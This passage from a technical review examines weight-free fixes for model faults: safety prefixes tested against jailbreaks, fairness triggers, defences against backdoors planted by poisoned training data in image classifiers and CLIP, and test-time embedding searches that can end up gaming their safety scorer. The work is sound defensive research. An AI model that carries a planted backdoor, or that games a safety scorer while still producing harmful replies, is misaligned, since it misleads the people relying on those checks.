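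The prefix leaves the faulty weights in place, so it is closer to a firewall rule that blocks a known attack than to a software patch that replaces the faulty code. This is adequate when the vendor runs the model, but customers who run it on their own machines can leave the prefix out.

The need for a safer reference model limits how quickly a vendor can respond to a new fault. Training the Llama 2 prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), but training its reference model took about 96. If no existing model handles the new fault well, the vendor first has to train one or write safe replies by hand.

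The reference model need not come from the same family, however, because the method uses only its text. Llama 2's toxic rate was 18.3 per cent with a prefix trained on replies from its own detoxified version, 8.3 per cent with replies from Aya and 5.0 per cent with replies from Llama 3. One safe model could supply training data for many older ones, including models too small or too specialised to replace.

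It is less certain how well the prefix would resist determined users. Arif and colleagues tried three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) on 100 harmful behaviours. All three succeeded every time against the compliant models and never against the patched ones. But one attack had only five attempts per behaviour, another was a simplified version of a stronger method, and a prefix that made the model refuse everything would also have passed. The team leaves open whether the prefix would withstand stronger adaptive attacks. In the Qualcomm experiments, where the training also preserved acceptable replies, the soft prompt improved the safety score on jailbreak prompts by only a little over 5 per cent.

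## Overriding bias and backdoors in fixed classifiers

Image and text classifiers can also learn biases and backdoors from their training data. A biased classifier tends to treat groups of people differently. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants to make the classifier give a chosen answer when the input contains a certain pattern. Researchers have tried to override both without changing the classifier's weights.

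### A fairness trigger for every input

Adversarial reprogramming gives a fixed network a new task through a learned change to its input. *Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to reduce bias in two classifiers. The first labels online comments from the Civil Comments collection as toxic or harmless. Some such classifiers treat the mere mention of a minority group as a sign of abuse. The second labels people in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, as blond or not, and its error rates differ between men and women.

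The owner attaches the same learned "fairness trigger" to every input. For comments, the trigger is five embedding vectors placed after the text. Each vector is either the embedding of a real word or a weighted average of such embeddings. For photographs, the trigger is either a 20-pixel-wide frame around a shrunken picture or an 80-pixel-wide square that covers part of the picture.

The team used two criteria of fairness:

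- **Demographic parity:** the prediction is statistically independent of the group.
- **Equalised odds:** the prediction is independent of the group among examples with the same true label.

Suppose a dataset has photographs of 100 women, 30 of them blond, and 100 men, 5 of them blond. A classifier that labels every photograph correctly satisfies equalised odds, because it makes no errors for either group. It violates demographic parity, because it labels 30 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men blond. The bias score for parity adds up each group's distance from the overall rate of 17.5 per cent, which gives 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. The score for equalised odds applies the same calculation to the false positive and false negative rates, and averages the two results.

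### Training against a discriminator

The trigger is trained to minimise L_util + λ·L_fair. The first term is the cross-entropy with the correct labels. The second depends on a discriminator, a separate network trained to predict the person's group from the classifier's output. For equalised odds, the discriminator also receives the true label.

The discriminator learns to guess the group, while the trigger learns to make those guesses worse without spoiling the classifier's answers. L_fair is the negative of the discriminator's cross-entropy. If the discriminator gives the correct group a probability of 0.9, L_fair is −0.11. If there are two equally common groups and the output contains no information about them, the discriminator can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, and L_fair falls to −0.69.

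Training requires group labels, but the finished trigger doesn't. The owner can attach it without knowing which group an input concerns.

### How false evidence hides the group

According to Zhang and colleagues, one fixed trigger can hide every person's group because it acts as false evidence about group membership. They assume that the classifier combines evidence about the label with an estimate of the person's group, which was useful in training because group and label were correlated. If the trigger points strongly enough to one group, the estimate becomes almost the same for every input, so it can no longer distinguish between people.

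In an invented example, half the comments concern group A and half concern group B. The classifier estimates the probability P(A) that a comment concerns A, and gives a harmless comment a toxicity score of 0.10 + 0.20 × P(A). If a comment's words are nine times as common in comments about A as in comments about B, P(A) is 0.9 and the score is 0.28. If they are nine times as common in comments about B, P(A) is 0.1 and the score is 0.12.

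Each comment now gets a trigger whose words are 1,000 times as common in comments about B as in comments about A. Under Bayes' rule, independent evidence multiplies the odds, so the odds of A against B go from 9:1 to 9:1,000 for the first comment and from 1:9 to 1:9,000 for the second. Both estimates of A's probability are now close to zero, and the scores are almost equal.

| Strength of trigger | P(A), first comment | P(A), second comment | Difference in score |
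|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.160 |
| 9 to 1 for B | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 to 1 for B | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The trigger shifts the log-odds of both comments by the same amount, much as a shared δ shifts every score equally in a linear model. The difference in score shrinks only because probabilities flatten out near zero, so this method also depends on nonlinearity. The classifier treats every comment as if it concerned group B rather than becoming neutral.

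Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the trigger's evidence for one group approaches certainty, the prediction's information about the true group, given the true label, approaches zero. The proof assumes that the evidence about label and the evidence about group come from separate features, and that inputs with overwhelming evidence for another group are rare. In the example, a comment with 1,000:1 odds for A would end up at even odds, so the trigger would not hide its group. The trigger must also be absent from the classifier's training data, or the classifier could have learned to ignore it.

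To test the explanation, the team trained separate classifiers to recognise the group and gave them the triggers with an empty text or a black image. The word trigger "paul long course parish body" scored 0.98 for Christian. Attaching it to a harmless comment about Muslims lowered the comment's toxicity score from 0.149 to 0.073. The photograph triggers scored 0.80 to 0.92 for male. If men and women were equally common, a score of 0.85 would mean odds of less than 6 to 1, so in the invented example much of the true evidence would still affect the prediction.

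### Fairness results

The comparison includes two methods that change the weights. Adversarial retraining trains the classifier on the full training set with a similar discriminator loss. Adversarial fine-tuning applies that loss to the trained classifier, using only the smaller tuning set also used for the triggers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the bias score for equalised odds. The settings keep accuracy near 92 per cent for comments and 95 per cent for faces.

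| Method | Comments used | Civil Comments | Faces used | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | – | 92.3 / 0.054 | – | 96.1 / 0.231 |
| Adversarial retraining | 223,858 | 91.9 / 0.023 | 161,143 | 95.2 / 0.181 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 45,180 | 92.4 / 0.042 | 1,627 | 94.7 / 0.209 |
| Trigger: averaged words / frame | 45,180 | 91.7 / 0.011 | 1,627 | 95.1 / 0.167 |
| Trigger: real words / square | 45,180 | 91.8 / 0.034 | 1,627 | 94.6 / 0.161 |

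On faces, both triggers did better than retraining with about a hundredth of the data, but most of the bias remained. At another setting, the frame reduced the bias score to 0.171 with no loss of accuracy. The square reduced it further to 0.121, about half the original score, but accuracy fell to 89.0 per cent.

Accuracy on Civil Comments should be judged against a baseline of 88.7 per cent, because only 11.3 per cent of the comments are toxic and a classifier could reach that score by calling every comment harmless. Such a classifier would also be perfectly fair by both criteria. Both weight-changing methods reached a bias score of zero at 88.8 per cent accuracy, probably by calling almost every comment harmless. The trigger in the table keeps about five sixths of the original classifier's lead over the baseline. A trigger trained for demographic parity lowered the demographic parity bias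 score from 0.036 to 0.001, but its accuracy was 90.7 per cent, which keeps less than three fifths of the lead.

The triggers also worked with very little tuning data. With 1 per cent of the comments, about 450, the averaged-word trigger lowered the equalised-odds score to 0.033, while adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 0.060. With about 16 faces, the frame lowered the score from 0.231 to 0.197. However, the team chose the best version of each method by its bias on a separate validation set of 19,867 faces with group labels, which an owner with only 16 labelled faces would not have.

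A trigger trained on one model worked about as well on another trained from a different random initialization. It also reduced bias in a model with a different design and task, though it lowered accuracy more. When the team could only submit inputs and had to estimate gradients from the outputs, the trigger still improved fairness, but accuracy fell sharply.

Adjusting the classifier's outputs also leaves the weights unchanged. For demographic parity on CelebA, one such method had a bias score of 0.047 at 91.9 per cent accuracy. The frame had a higher bias score, 0.072, and lower accuracy, 91.1 per cent. The square had a slightly lower bias score than the output adjustment, 0.040, at 91.7 per cent accuracy. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) found that prompt-based fixes for language models helped somewhat but were generally less controllable and less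 effective than fairness-aware training or output adjustment.

### Backdoors and the limits of cleaning the input

A backdoor usually enters a model through poisoned training data. In BadNets, an early attack, the attacker adds a small square to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but gives the target class whenever the square appears. The square is the trigger, used here by an attacker rather than the model's owner. Other triggers include a faint picture over the whole image (the Blended attack), a slight warp (WaNet) and a rotation by a particular angle (BATT).

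A user who has downloaded a backdoored model can try to destroy the trigger by altering each image before classification. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao et al., 2025) explains why this creates a trade-off between accuracy and protection. Mild changes leave the trigger working, while strong ones also destroy the details that identify the object. As long as the model's answers keep their usual meaning, an altered image of a bird must still have the features that the model associates with birds to be classified correctly.

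Their theorem shows that the classifier's output changes on average by at most 2α√K·W, where K is the number of classes, W is the distance between the distributions of internal features before and after the alteration, and α is a constant that depends on the alteration. Changing the answer for a triggered image therefore requires a large enough W, which again conflicts with the small W needed to keep the features of clean images in place. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, a large W permits a changed answer but does not guarantee one.

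### Shuffling the labels

REFINE avoids this conflict by changing what the classifier's labels mean. The defender shuffles the labels at random so that none keeps its original meaning. In one shuffle, "bird" means "automobile". A U-Net, a trainable network that outputs an image the same size as its input, must then turn a photograph of a car into an image that the frozen classifier labels "bird". The new image doesn't have to look like a car, so the U-Net can change the photograph drastically.

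Training requires clean images but no labels:

1. Run the original classifier on the clean images and record its answers.
2. Pass the same images through the U-Net and the frozen classifier, and translate the new answers using the shuffled labels.
3. Compare the translated answers with the recorded ones, and adjust only the U-Net.

The loss is the cross-entropy from this comparison plus a weighted contrastive loss, which draws transformed images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. For image i and another image p of the same class, it is

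−log[ exp(xᵢ·xₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(xᵢ·xₐ/τ) ],

averaged over all such p. Here x stands for a transformed image, the sum covers every other image in the batch, and τ is a scaling constant. If a batch contains one match and one non-match that are equally similar to image i, the loss is 0.69. If the match's scaled similarity is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13.

REFINE is instance-adaptive because the U-Net's output depends on the image. Unlike a small bounded perturbation, it has no budget ζ limiting the change to each pixel, and people cannot recognise anything in the transformed images.

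### REFINE's results and what they measure

The next table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and then attack success, the percentage of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. BDMAE masks and reconstructs parts of the image, and BTI-DBF tries to infer the trigger and remove it.

| Attack | No defence | BDMAE | BTI-DBF | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.24 / 100 | 89.53 / 3.18 | 89.14 / 5.60 | 90.43 / 0.78 |
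| Blended | 91.04 / 100 | 89.08 / 84.80 | 87.44 / 61.52 | 89.85 / 1.73 |
| WaNet | 91.15 / 99.97 | 87.45 / 99.92 | 88.64 / 4.37 | 90.33 / 0.97 |
| BATT | 92.48 / 100 | 91.71 / 100 | 89.89 / 4.80 | 90.54 / 1.21 |

REFINE kept the attack success rate below 3 per cent for all seven attacks tested, both on CIFAR-10 and on 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it rose slightly for three attacks and fell by up to 4.5 points for the other four.

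The shuffled labels are essential. Without them, attack success stayed between 63 and 99.5 per cent for six of the seven attacks. But shuffling can also lower attack success without correcting the prediction. Suppose the photograph shows a frog, the attacker's target is "bird", and the trigger still works after the U-Net transforms the image. The frozen classifier outputs "bird", which the defender reads as "automobile". The attack counts as a failure, although the label is still wrong. The tables don't show how often triggered images get the right label. A plot of one class places triggered and clean images together after transformation, which suggests that many triggered images are labelled correctly.

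It is also unclear how much the frozen classifier contributes. In a version of REFINE for models whose internals are hidden, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller classifier to imitate the original on clean images. For six of the seven attacks, this copy without REFINE had an attack success rate of at most 4.3 per cent and was 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the original with REFINE. For the seventh, WaNet, the copy's attack success rate was 99.84 per cent. A customer with enough clean images might therefore do better to train a copy, provided they could check that the backdoor had not carried over as it did with WaNet.

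REFINE needs many clean images. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy fell from 92.31 to 83.93 per cent under BadNets, and with a tenth, it fell from 91.18 to 78.02. Attack success stayed below 3 per cent in both cases. *SemPurify* (2026), a later input-cleaning defence, calls the need for clean data from the same distribution restrictive and says it is rarely met in practice. A simpler perturbation performed worse than the U-Net. When Chen and colleagues learned only a border around the image, accuracy fell to about 75 per cent, and the WaNet attack still succeeded 25.76 per cent of the time.

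### Weight changes and an informed attacker

The REFINE experiments included only one weight-changing defence, ordinary fine-tuning against BadNets. It lowered attack success from 100 to 91.67 per cent, and adding REFINE lowered it to 0.87 per cent. This is a weak comparison because stronger repairs exist. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports on five weight-changing defences against BadNets on ImageNet. Attack success was below 1 per cent after three of them and above 99 per cent after the other two. Accuracy was 74.2 per cent after one of the successful defences but only 52.5 per cent after another. In *When the World Lies* (2026), four repairs weakened but did not fully remove a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change.

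Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how REFINE works. The attacker trains the backdoored model together with a simulated U-Net and a random shuffle, aiming to keep the backdoor working when REFINE's loss is already low. REFINE still reduced attack success from 100 to 0.98 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to 1.09 per cent on ImageNet. The extra training lowered the backdoored model's own accuracy from 91.74 to 84.53 per cent on CIFAR-10.

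The attack is difficult because the defender picks a new label shuffle and trains a new U-Net after the attacker has acted. With ten classes, there are more than 1.3 million shuffles in which no label keeps its meaning. But the test covers only one attack strategy, and the team acknowledges that a more advanced attack might succeed because REFINE has no theoretical guarantee.

### Repelling old features in CLIP

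The CLIP model matches pictures with text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". It is trained on picture-text pairs from the web, where an attacker can plant poisoned ones. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) created backdoored versions of CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned.

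The defence keeps all of CLIP's original weights frozen. It learns 50 vectors for each of the later layers of the image encoder and adds them to that layer's input. In total it learns 0.34 million numbers, compared with 126 million weights. Because it adds the vectors inside the network, the method is only partly an input perturbation.

After ordinary prompt tuning on clean pictures, BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model, still succeeded 98.14 per cent of the time. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so tuning on them doesn't train the vectors to suppress it. Zhang, He and colleagues therefore add a second term to the classification loss, the cosine similarity between each layer's new features and the original ones. Lowering this similarity pushes the new features away from the originals, while the classification loss preserves those that help identify the object. The trigger's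 features don't help with that, so they tend to disappear.

The table gives attack success, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, and accuracy on pictures with the BadCLIP trigger, in that order. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the whole model, and a linear probe trains a new final layer.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | BadCLIP | Accuracy with BadCLIP trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.69 / 63.04 | 98.52 / 62.64 | 99.83 / 61.33 | 0.18 |
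| CleanCLIP | 23.79 / 57.91 | 0.25 / 57.69 | 89.70 / 57.55 | 4.25 |
| Linear probe | 3.05 / 59.64 | 5.52 / 59.69 | 99.70 / 59.33 | 5.64 |
| Repulsive prompts | 0.05 / 62.76 | 0.02 / 62.36 | 2.76 / 61.81 | 53.90 |

The REFINE results do not include the measure in the last column. With repulsive prompts, CLIP usually identifies the object despite the trigger, and its accuracy is close to the 55.34 per cent of a model without a backdoor.

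Training took 45 minutes and used 16 pictures per class, while CleanCLIP took almost four hours and used 250,000 pairs. But much of the protection comes from the repelling loss rather than from freezing the weights. Fine-tuning the image encoder on ImageNet with the same loss reduced BadCLIP's success rate to zero, with 59.22 per cent accuracy, although the model could no longer recognise classes outside the training set.

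Discarding features also lowers accuracy on unusual pictures. The BadNets model's accuracy fell from 31.47 to 16.52 per cent on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The prompts also don't protect against ordinary adversarial examples. The ImageNet tests all used "banana" as the attacker's target, and *InverTune* (2025) shows that the choice of target can affect how well a defence works. Against another defence, PAR, the BadCLIP attack's success rate rose from 11.72 to 36.07 per cent when the target changed from "ski" to "lemon".

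Repulsive prompts require access to the model's internal layers. For customers who lack that access, *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a defence that works at inference and treats the model as a black box.

### Faults that testing may not show

Bias appears on ordinary inputs, so an owner with group labels can measure it, train a trigger to reduce it and check the result on new examples. The main limitation is that this misses bias affecting any group the labels leave out.

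A backdoor may never appear in such tests. CLIP classified 62.01 per cent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly before poisoning and 63.04 per cent after the BadNets attack, so checking its accuracy on clean pictures would not have revealed the backdoor. Researchers can measure attack success because they planted the trigger, but a customer usually doesn't know what the trigger is or whether one exists.

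Even knowing the trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that after weight-changing repairs had reduced the original trigger's success to chance, other patterns still activated the backdoor more than 90 per cent of the time. They did not test input-based defences such as REFINE, which might have the same weakness.

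The owner of a biased classifier can adjust λ until the measured balance of fairness and accuracy is acceptable. A customer worried about a backdoor can measure how much a defence reduces accuracy on clean images, but usually cannot tell whether it has blocked anything.

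## Searching for a safer embedding one prompt at a time

The methods described so far all need preparation, such as training a prefix, a generator or a gate. Two papers from Yale University describe an approach that needs none. For each new prompt, the system makes random changes to the embeddings, has a scoring model rate the resulting replies, and uses the ratings to adjust the embeddings until the reply scores low enough. It then starts over for the next prompt.

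*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, February 2026) uses this search, under the name TIDE, to reduce toxic language. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, April 2026) applies it to harmful requests under the name TSA.

### Estimating a direction from scores

The score has no usable gradient because the model generates its reply by choosing one token after another, and the scorer is a remote service that returns only numbers. Zeroth-order optimisation needs only these numbers. ECO also estimates a slope from differences in score, but only for one noise strength and before deployment. Here the search is over the whole prompt, represented as a table X with one row of d numbers for each of its T tokens.

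Let f(X) be the model's reply and h its score, from 0 for harmless to 1 for very harmful. The search tries to lower Φ(X) = h(f(X)). It estimates the gradient as

g = (1/N) × Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ.

Each Uᵢ is a table with the same shape as X, filled with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number μ sets the size of the trial changes, and N is the number of trials. Each trial shifts g in the direction of Uᵢ if the score rises and in the opposite direction if it falls.

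On average, g equals the gradient of a smoothed score, the mean of Φ over random changes to X. Smoothing matters because a reply can change abruptly, for example from compliance to refusal. A larger μ smooths more, but g then reflects less of how Φ behaves close to X.

Each step of the search has five parts:

1. Generate a reply from the current embeddings and score it.
2. Generate and score N more replies, each from a randomly changed copy of the embeddings.
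3. Compute g and divide it by its length ‖g‖.
4. Replace X with X − η × g/‖g‖, where η is the step length.
5. If the cosine similarity between the new and the original embeddings is below 0.2, move the new ones back to that limit.

The search takes at most ten steps and stops early once the score is below 0.5 for TIDE or 0.1 for TSA. TSA also checks the score before the first step, but TIDE does not, so TIDE changes every prompt at least once.

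For an invented example, suppose the prompt has one token with two coordinates, X = (1, 1), and its reply scores 0.60. With μ = 0.1, the search tries two directions. The direction (1, 0.5) gives a reply that scores 0.50, and (−0.5, 1) gives one that scores 0.80. The changes in score divided by μ are −1 and 2, so

g = ½ × [−1 × (1, 0.5) + 2 × (−0.5, 1)] = (−1, 0.75).

The vector g has length 1.25, so g/‖g‖ is (−0.8, 0.6). With η = 0.5, the new embedding is (1.4, 0.7). It has moved towards the first trial and, more strongly, away from the second, which changed the score twice as much as the first.

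### Less toxic continuations

TIDE's main test used the 1,199 "challenging" openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Four models wrote three 20-token continuations of each opening. Perspective scored the continuations, and those above 0.5 counted as toxic. The main competing method, RAD, uses a learned reward model to change next-token probabilities. The table shows RAD at the setting whose perplexity is closest to TIDE's.

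| Model | Toxic rate, original → TIDE | Perplexity, original → TIDE | RAD: toxic rate / perplexity | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% → 6.0% | 3.54 → 5.21 | 9.8% / 5.19 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.28 → 4.20 | 20.2% / 4.41 | 1.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% → 0.2% | 3.36 → 4.57 | 12.1% / 4.31 | 2.40 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.13 → 5.53 | 12.0% / 5.50 | 3.17 |

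The toxic rate overstates TIDE's advantage, because TIDE stops at a score of 0.5, the same threshold that defines the rate. The advantage is smaller when we take the highest score among each opening's continuations and average it over all openings. For Llama, this average was 0.184 with TIDE and 0.194 with RAD. For GPT-2, it was 0.156 with TIDE and 0.209 with RAD. DeStein, which edits activations, reached 0.116 on GPT-2 but raised perplexity to 8.72.

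On two milder sets of prompts, ATTAQ and BOLD, the search averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 steps and hardly changed perplexity. Most of those prompts did not need changing. On BOLD, the original Llama model produced a toxic continuation for only 0.3 per cent of prompts, but TIDE always takes at least one step, so it modified all 23,679.

### Chat models and harmful requests

TSA minimises the highest of the 13 scores that OpenAI's moderation service gives a text, one for each category, such as harassment, self-harm or illicit advice. The service also flags texts as harmful, using thresholds that OpenAI does not disclose.

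Saglam and Kalogerias tested five instruction-tuned models on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which disguises them with role play and other methods, and on 400 direct requests from HarmBench. The table shows how many prompts led to replies that the service flagged. Steps and seconds are averages over the WildJailbreak prompts that needed a search.

| Model | WildJailbreak, original → TSA | HarmBench, original → TSA | Steps | Seconds |
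|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 2.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 5.7 | 21.1 |

Three other defences, SmoothLLM, RESTA and AdaSteer, left between 85 and 199 flagged prompts for Llama on WildJailbreak. SmoothLLM takes a vote among replies to randomly misspelled prompts, RESTA does the same with noisy embeddings, and AdaSteer edits activations. On HarmBench, AdaSteer increased the count from 17 to 22, and RESTA increased it to 25.

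However, TSA was the only method with access to the scorer that graded the test. A simple filter that sends each reply to the same service and replaces flagged ones with a fixed refusal would also leave none flagged, using one scoring call per reply. TSA's extra computation would be worthwhile only if its replies were better than the fixed refusal, and the study does not measure how useful its replies are.

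The moderation score also rates the text of a reply, not whether the model complied. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a refusal can score high if it repeats the harmful request. Some of the replies that TSA "repaired" may therefore have been refusals already.

### Replies that were already safe

As a control, Saglam and Kalogerias used 210 WildJailbreak prompts that look like jailbreaks but have harmless aims. The average moderation score did not rise for any model, and they concluded that safe replies kept their substance.

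For replies scoring below 0.1, this follows from the algorithm, which stops before changing the embeddings. But the search also changed some replies to harmless requests. GPT-OSS had no flagged replies in this set, yet its highest score fell from 0.270 to 0.097, so at least one unflagged reply went through the search. A violent scene in a short story could plausibly score in that range. The moderation score doesn't measure whether the new reply still does what the user asked, so the control rules out a rise in measured harm but not a loss of usefulness.

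### How far the embeddings move

Unlike DeconIEP, neither method caps individual coordinates. The cosine limit of 0.2 is very loose. It allows an angle of 78 degrees, so an embedding table could move at right angles to its original direction by nearly five times its original length before reaching the limit.

The step length is the tighter restriction. For Llama, TSA uses η = 1.3. If ‖g‖ is the length of the whole table, a step on a prompt of 142 tokens, the WildJailbreak average, changes each coordinate by about 0.0017, which is close to DeconIEP's cap of 0.001. The trial changes, with μ = 0.1, are about 60 times larger, so TSA bases its small step on replies to much more heavily altered prompts.

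In both studies, every adjusted vector stayed closer to its original token's embedding than to any other token's. This is only weak evidence that the vectors moved slightly. A vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens leaves most of a space with thousands of dimensions empty, so a vector can move some distance without approaching another token.

Surprisingly, one small step is usually enough for Llama, even though the estimate of its direction must be rough. A 142-token prompt has about 580,000 coordinates, and TSA tries only eight directions. In a linear model, its step would lower the score by only about 0.4 per cent as much as a step of equal length along the true gradient. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that most of Llama's flagged prompts lie near a broad region of safe replies, and they found that even a single trial direction could be enough.

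If so, random steps might work nearly as well. Neither paper includes a control that takes steps of the same length in random directions and stops at the first reply that scores below the threshold. SmoothLLM and RESTA use random changes, but they don't use the moderation score to choose among replies.

### Satisfying the scorer

A search that lowers a safety score can succeed by making the reply safer or by finding a harmful reply that the scorer misses. The risk of such a miss grows with each extra reply scored, and a search guided by the score could find these mistakes faster than a random search would.

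Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed this problem for best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. They proved that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. In the harmful case, quality rises at first and then falls while the score continues to improve. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) links such failures to scoring models that favour certain formatting and surface patterns. The 2025 proof covers a family of sampling methods, not searches over embeddings, but those searches also favour whatever raises the score.

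Most TSA searches stop after one or two steps, which gives some protection because it leaves few chances to exploit an error. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced Llama's average score to 0.001, but a lower score at that level does not necessarily mean a safer reply.

The moderation service has considerable gaps that the search could exploit. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports its accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as 0.950 for sexual content but 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, tested it on 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. The service detected between 38 and 95 per cent of them, depending on the category, including 46 per cent of those involving privacy. In the same test, the classifier Qwen3Guard detected at least 85 per cent in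 every category. Regrading TSA's replies with such a classifier would be an easy way to check whether they are safer.

Saglam and Kalogerias also evaluated TIDE with a second scorer, Detoxify. TIDE still had lower average maximum toxicity than RAD at similar perplexity, though for Llama the difference was only 0.123 against 0.127. Detoxify is also not fully independent of Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, and shares Perspective's notion of toxicity.

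Perspective has known biases. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A search that uses such a scorer could lower the toxicity score by steering the model away from any mention of gay people. Hartmann and colleagues describe how these errors go unnoticed when developers use the same tool to shape a system and then evaluate it.

The scorer can also change or disappear. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this problem by rescoring all the rival methods. But Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so anyone using TIDE after that will need another scorer and probably new settings.

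### Randomness between runs

Both the trial directions and the replies are random. Both studies mostly used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most likely token, but two searches on the same prompt can still end at different embeddings. Saglam and Kalogerias omit error bars for TSA because they consider the effects far larger than any plausible random variation. That is reasonable for a fall from 218 flagged prompts to none, but less so for small differences such as 17 versus 13 on HarmBench.

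More variable replies make the scores noisier. In a TIDE experiment at temperature 1, each evaluation averaged the scores of eight continuations. The team then sampled 25 continuations per opening, and none scored above 0.5 for either GPT-2 or Qwen3, compared with toxic rates of 99.1 and 63.7 per cent for the original models. The stopping rule does not explain why no continuation scored above 0.5, since the average can be below 0.5 even when some individual scores are above it. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

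After a reply passes the check, generating another from the adjusted embeddings could produce a different reply that has not been scored. An owner can avoid this uncertainty by sending the user the exact reply that passed.

### The cost of each request

Each step requires generating N + 1 replies and scoring each one. With N = 8, a TSA search that succeeds after one step generates ten replies, including the one that passes. TIDE uses N = 16 for Llama, so an average search generates more than 50 short continuations. Running the trials in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

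TIDE took an average of 9.0 seconds per opening for Llama, compared with 1.0 for RAD. A few difficult openings raised TIDE's average well above its median of 3.3 seconds. TSA took 12.2 seconds per search for Llama on two graphics processors, including 1.7 seconds waiting for the moderation service.

Most requests need no search. If only the 218 flagged prompts had needed one, the average search time across all 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests would have been 1.3 seconds. The true average is probably higher, because TSA also searches when an unflagged reply scores above 0.1. Every user must also wait for the full reply to be generated and scored before seeing any text.

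Learning a perturbation once moves most of the computation from individual requests to training. The safety prefix that Arif and colleagues trained for Llama 2 took about 1.7 GPU-hours and added 2.5 per cent overhead to each request. Ignoring differences in hardware, that training takes as long as about 250 TSA searches, or about 14,000 if the vendor must also train the reference model. A generator like DeconIEP's also moves the work to training, then needs only one pass per prompt. Searching makes more sense when harmful replies are rare or when the rules change often, because a new scorer takes effect immediately.

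Like DeconIEP, both methods require access to the model's input embeddings, but they do not need its gradients.

### Models with a harmful fine-tune

None of the nine models acquired its unwanted behaviour through fine-tuning. TIDE's four models were only pre-trained, and learned toxic language from web text. TSA's five had been fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the search dealt with cases where this training had failed.

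The results show that a search can steer a fine-tuned model when the model can already produce a safer reply. Saglam and Kalogerias write that TSA "amplifies existing safety alignment" and does not fully replace it. They base this largely on Gemma 3, which still gave many harmful replies with TSA. They also suggest another possible explanation for Gemma's results, which is that it is the smallest of the five models and has the shortest embeddings. TIDE worked without any safety training, though finding 20 inoffensive words is easier than turning a harmful answer into a safe one.

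Fine-tuning that destroys a model's refusals could leave TSA with little to amplify. If every trial reply is about equally harmful, the differences in score are mostly noise and g doesn't point in a useful direction. Saglam and Kalogerias similarly explain that reversing the search failed to make safe models produce harmful text because nearly all the trial replies scored low.

Other learned faults would need different scorers. A moderation service cannot detect a memorised test answer or a particular person's address unless someone supplies a description of it, and that description must then be stored, which is also a drawback of gates. A backdoor that makes a model give a wrong but polite answer would not raise the moderation score.

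Arif and colleagues made models over-compliant by fine-tuning them. Running TSA on each model before and after that fine-tuning, and grading the replies with a second classifier, would directly test how much of the search's success depends on the safety training that the fine-tuning weakened.

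## How input perturbations compare with changing weights or activations

A developer can change a model's behaviour at its input, in its weights, or in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Earlier comparisons of forget vectors and the safety prefix with weight changes relied mainly on test scores. An owner also has to consider what each approach requires and what it leaves in the model.

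| | Input | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Pixels or embeddings, and usually gradients during training | The output of at least one layer, on every request | Some or all of the weights, and usually their gradients |
| Data | Usually examples to forget and to retain | The same, or none if an earlier model supplies the activations | Usually the same, though one example can be enough |
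| Reference model | Needed by some methods | Needed by some methods | Often a copy of the original model |
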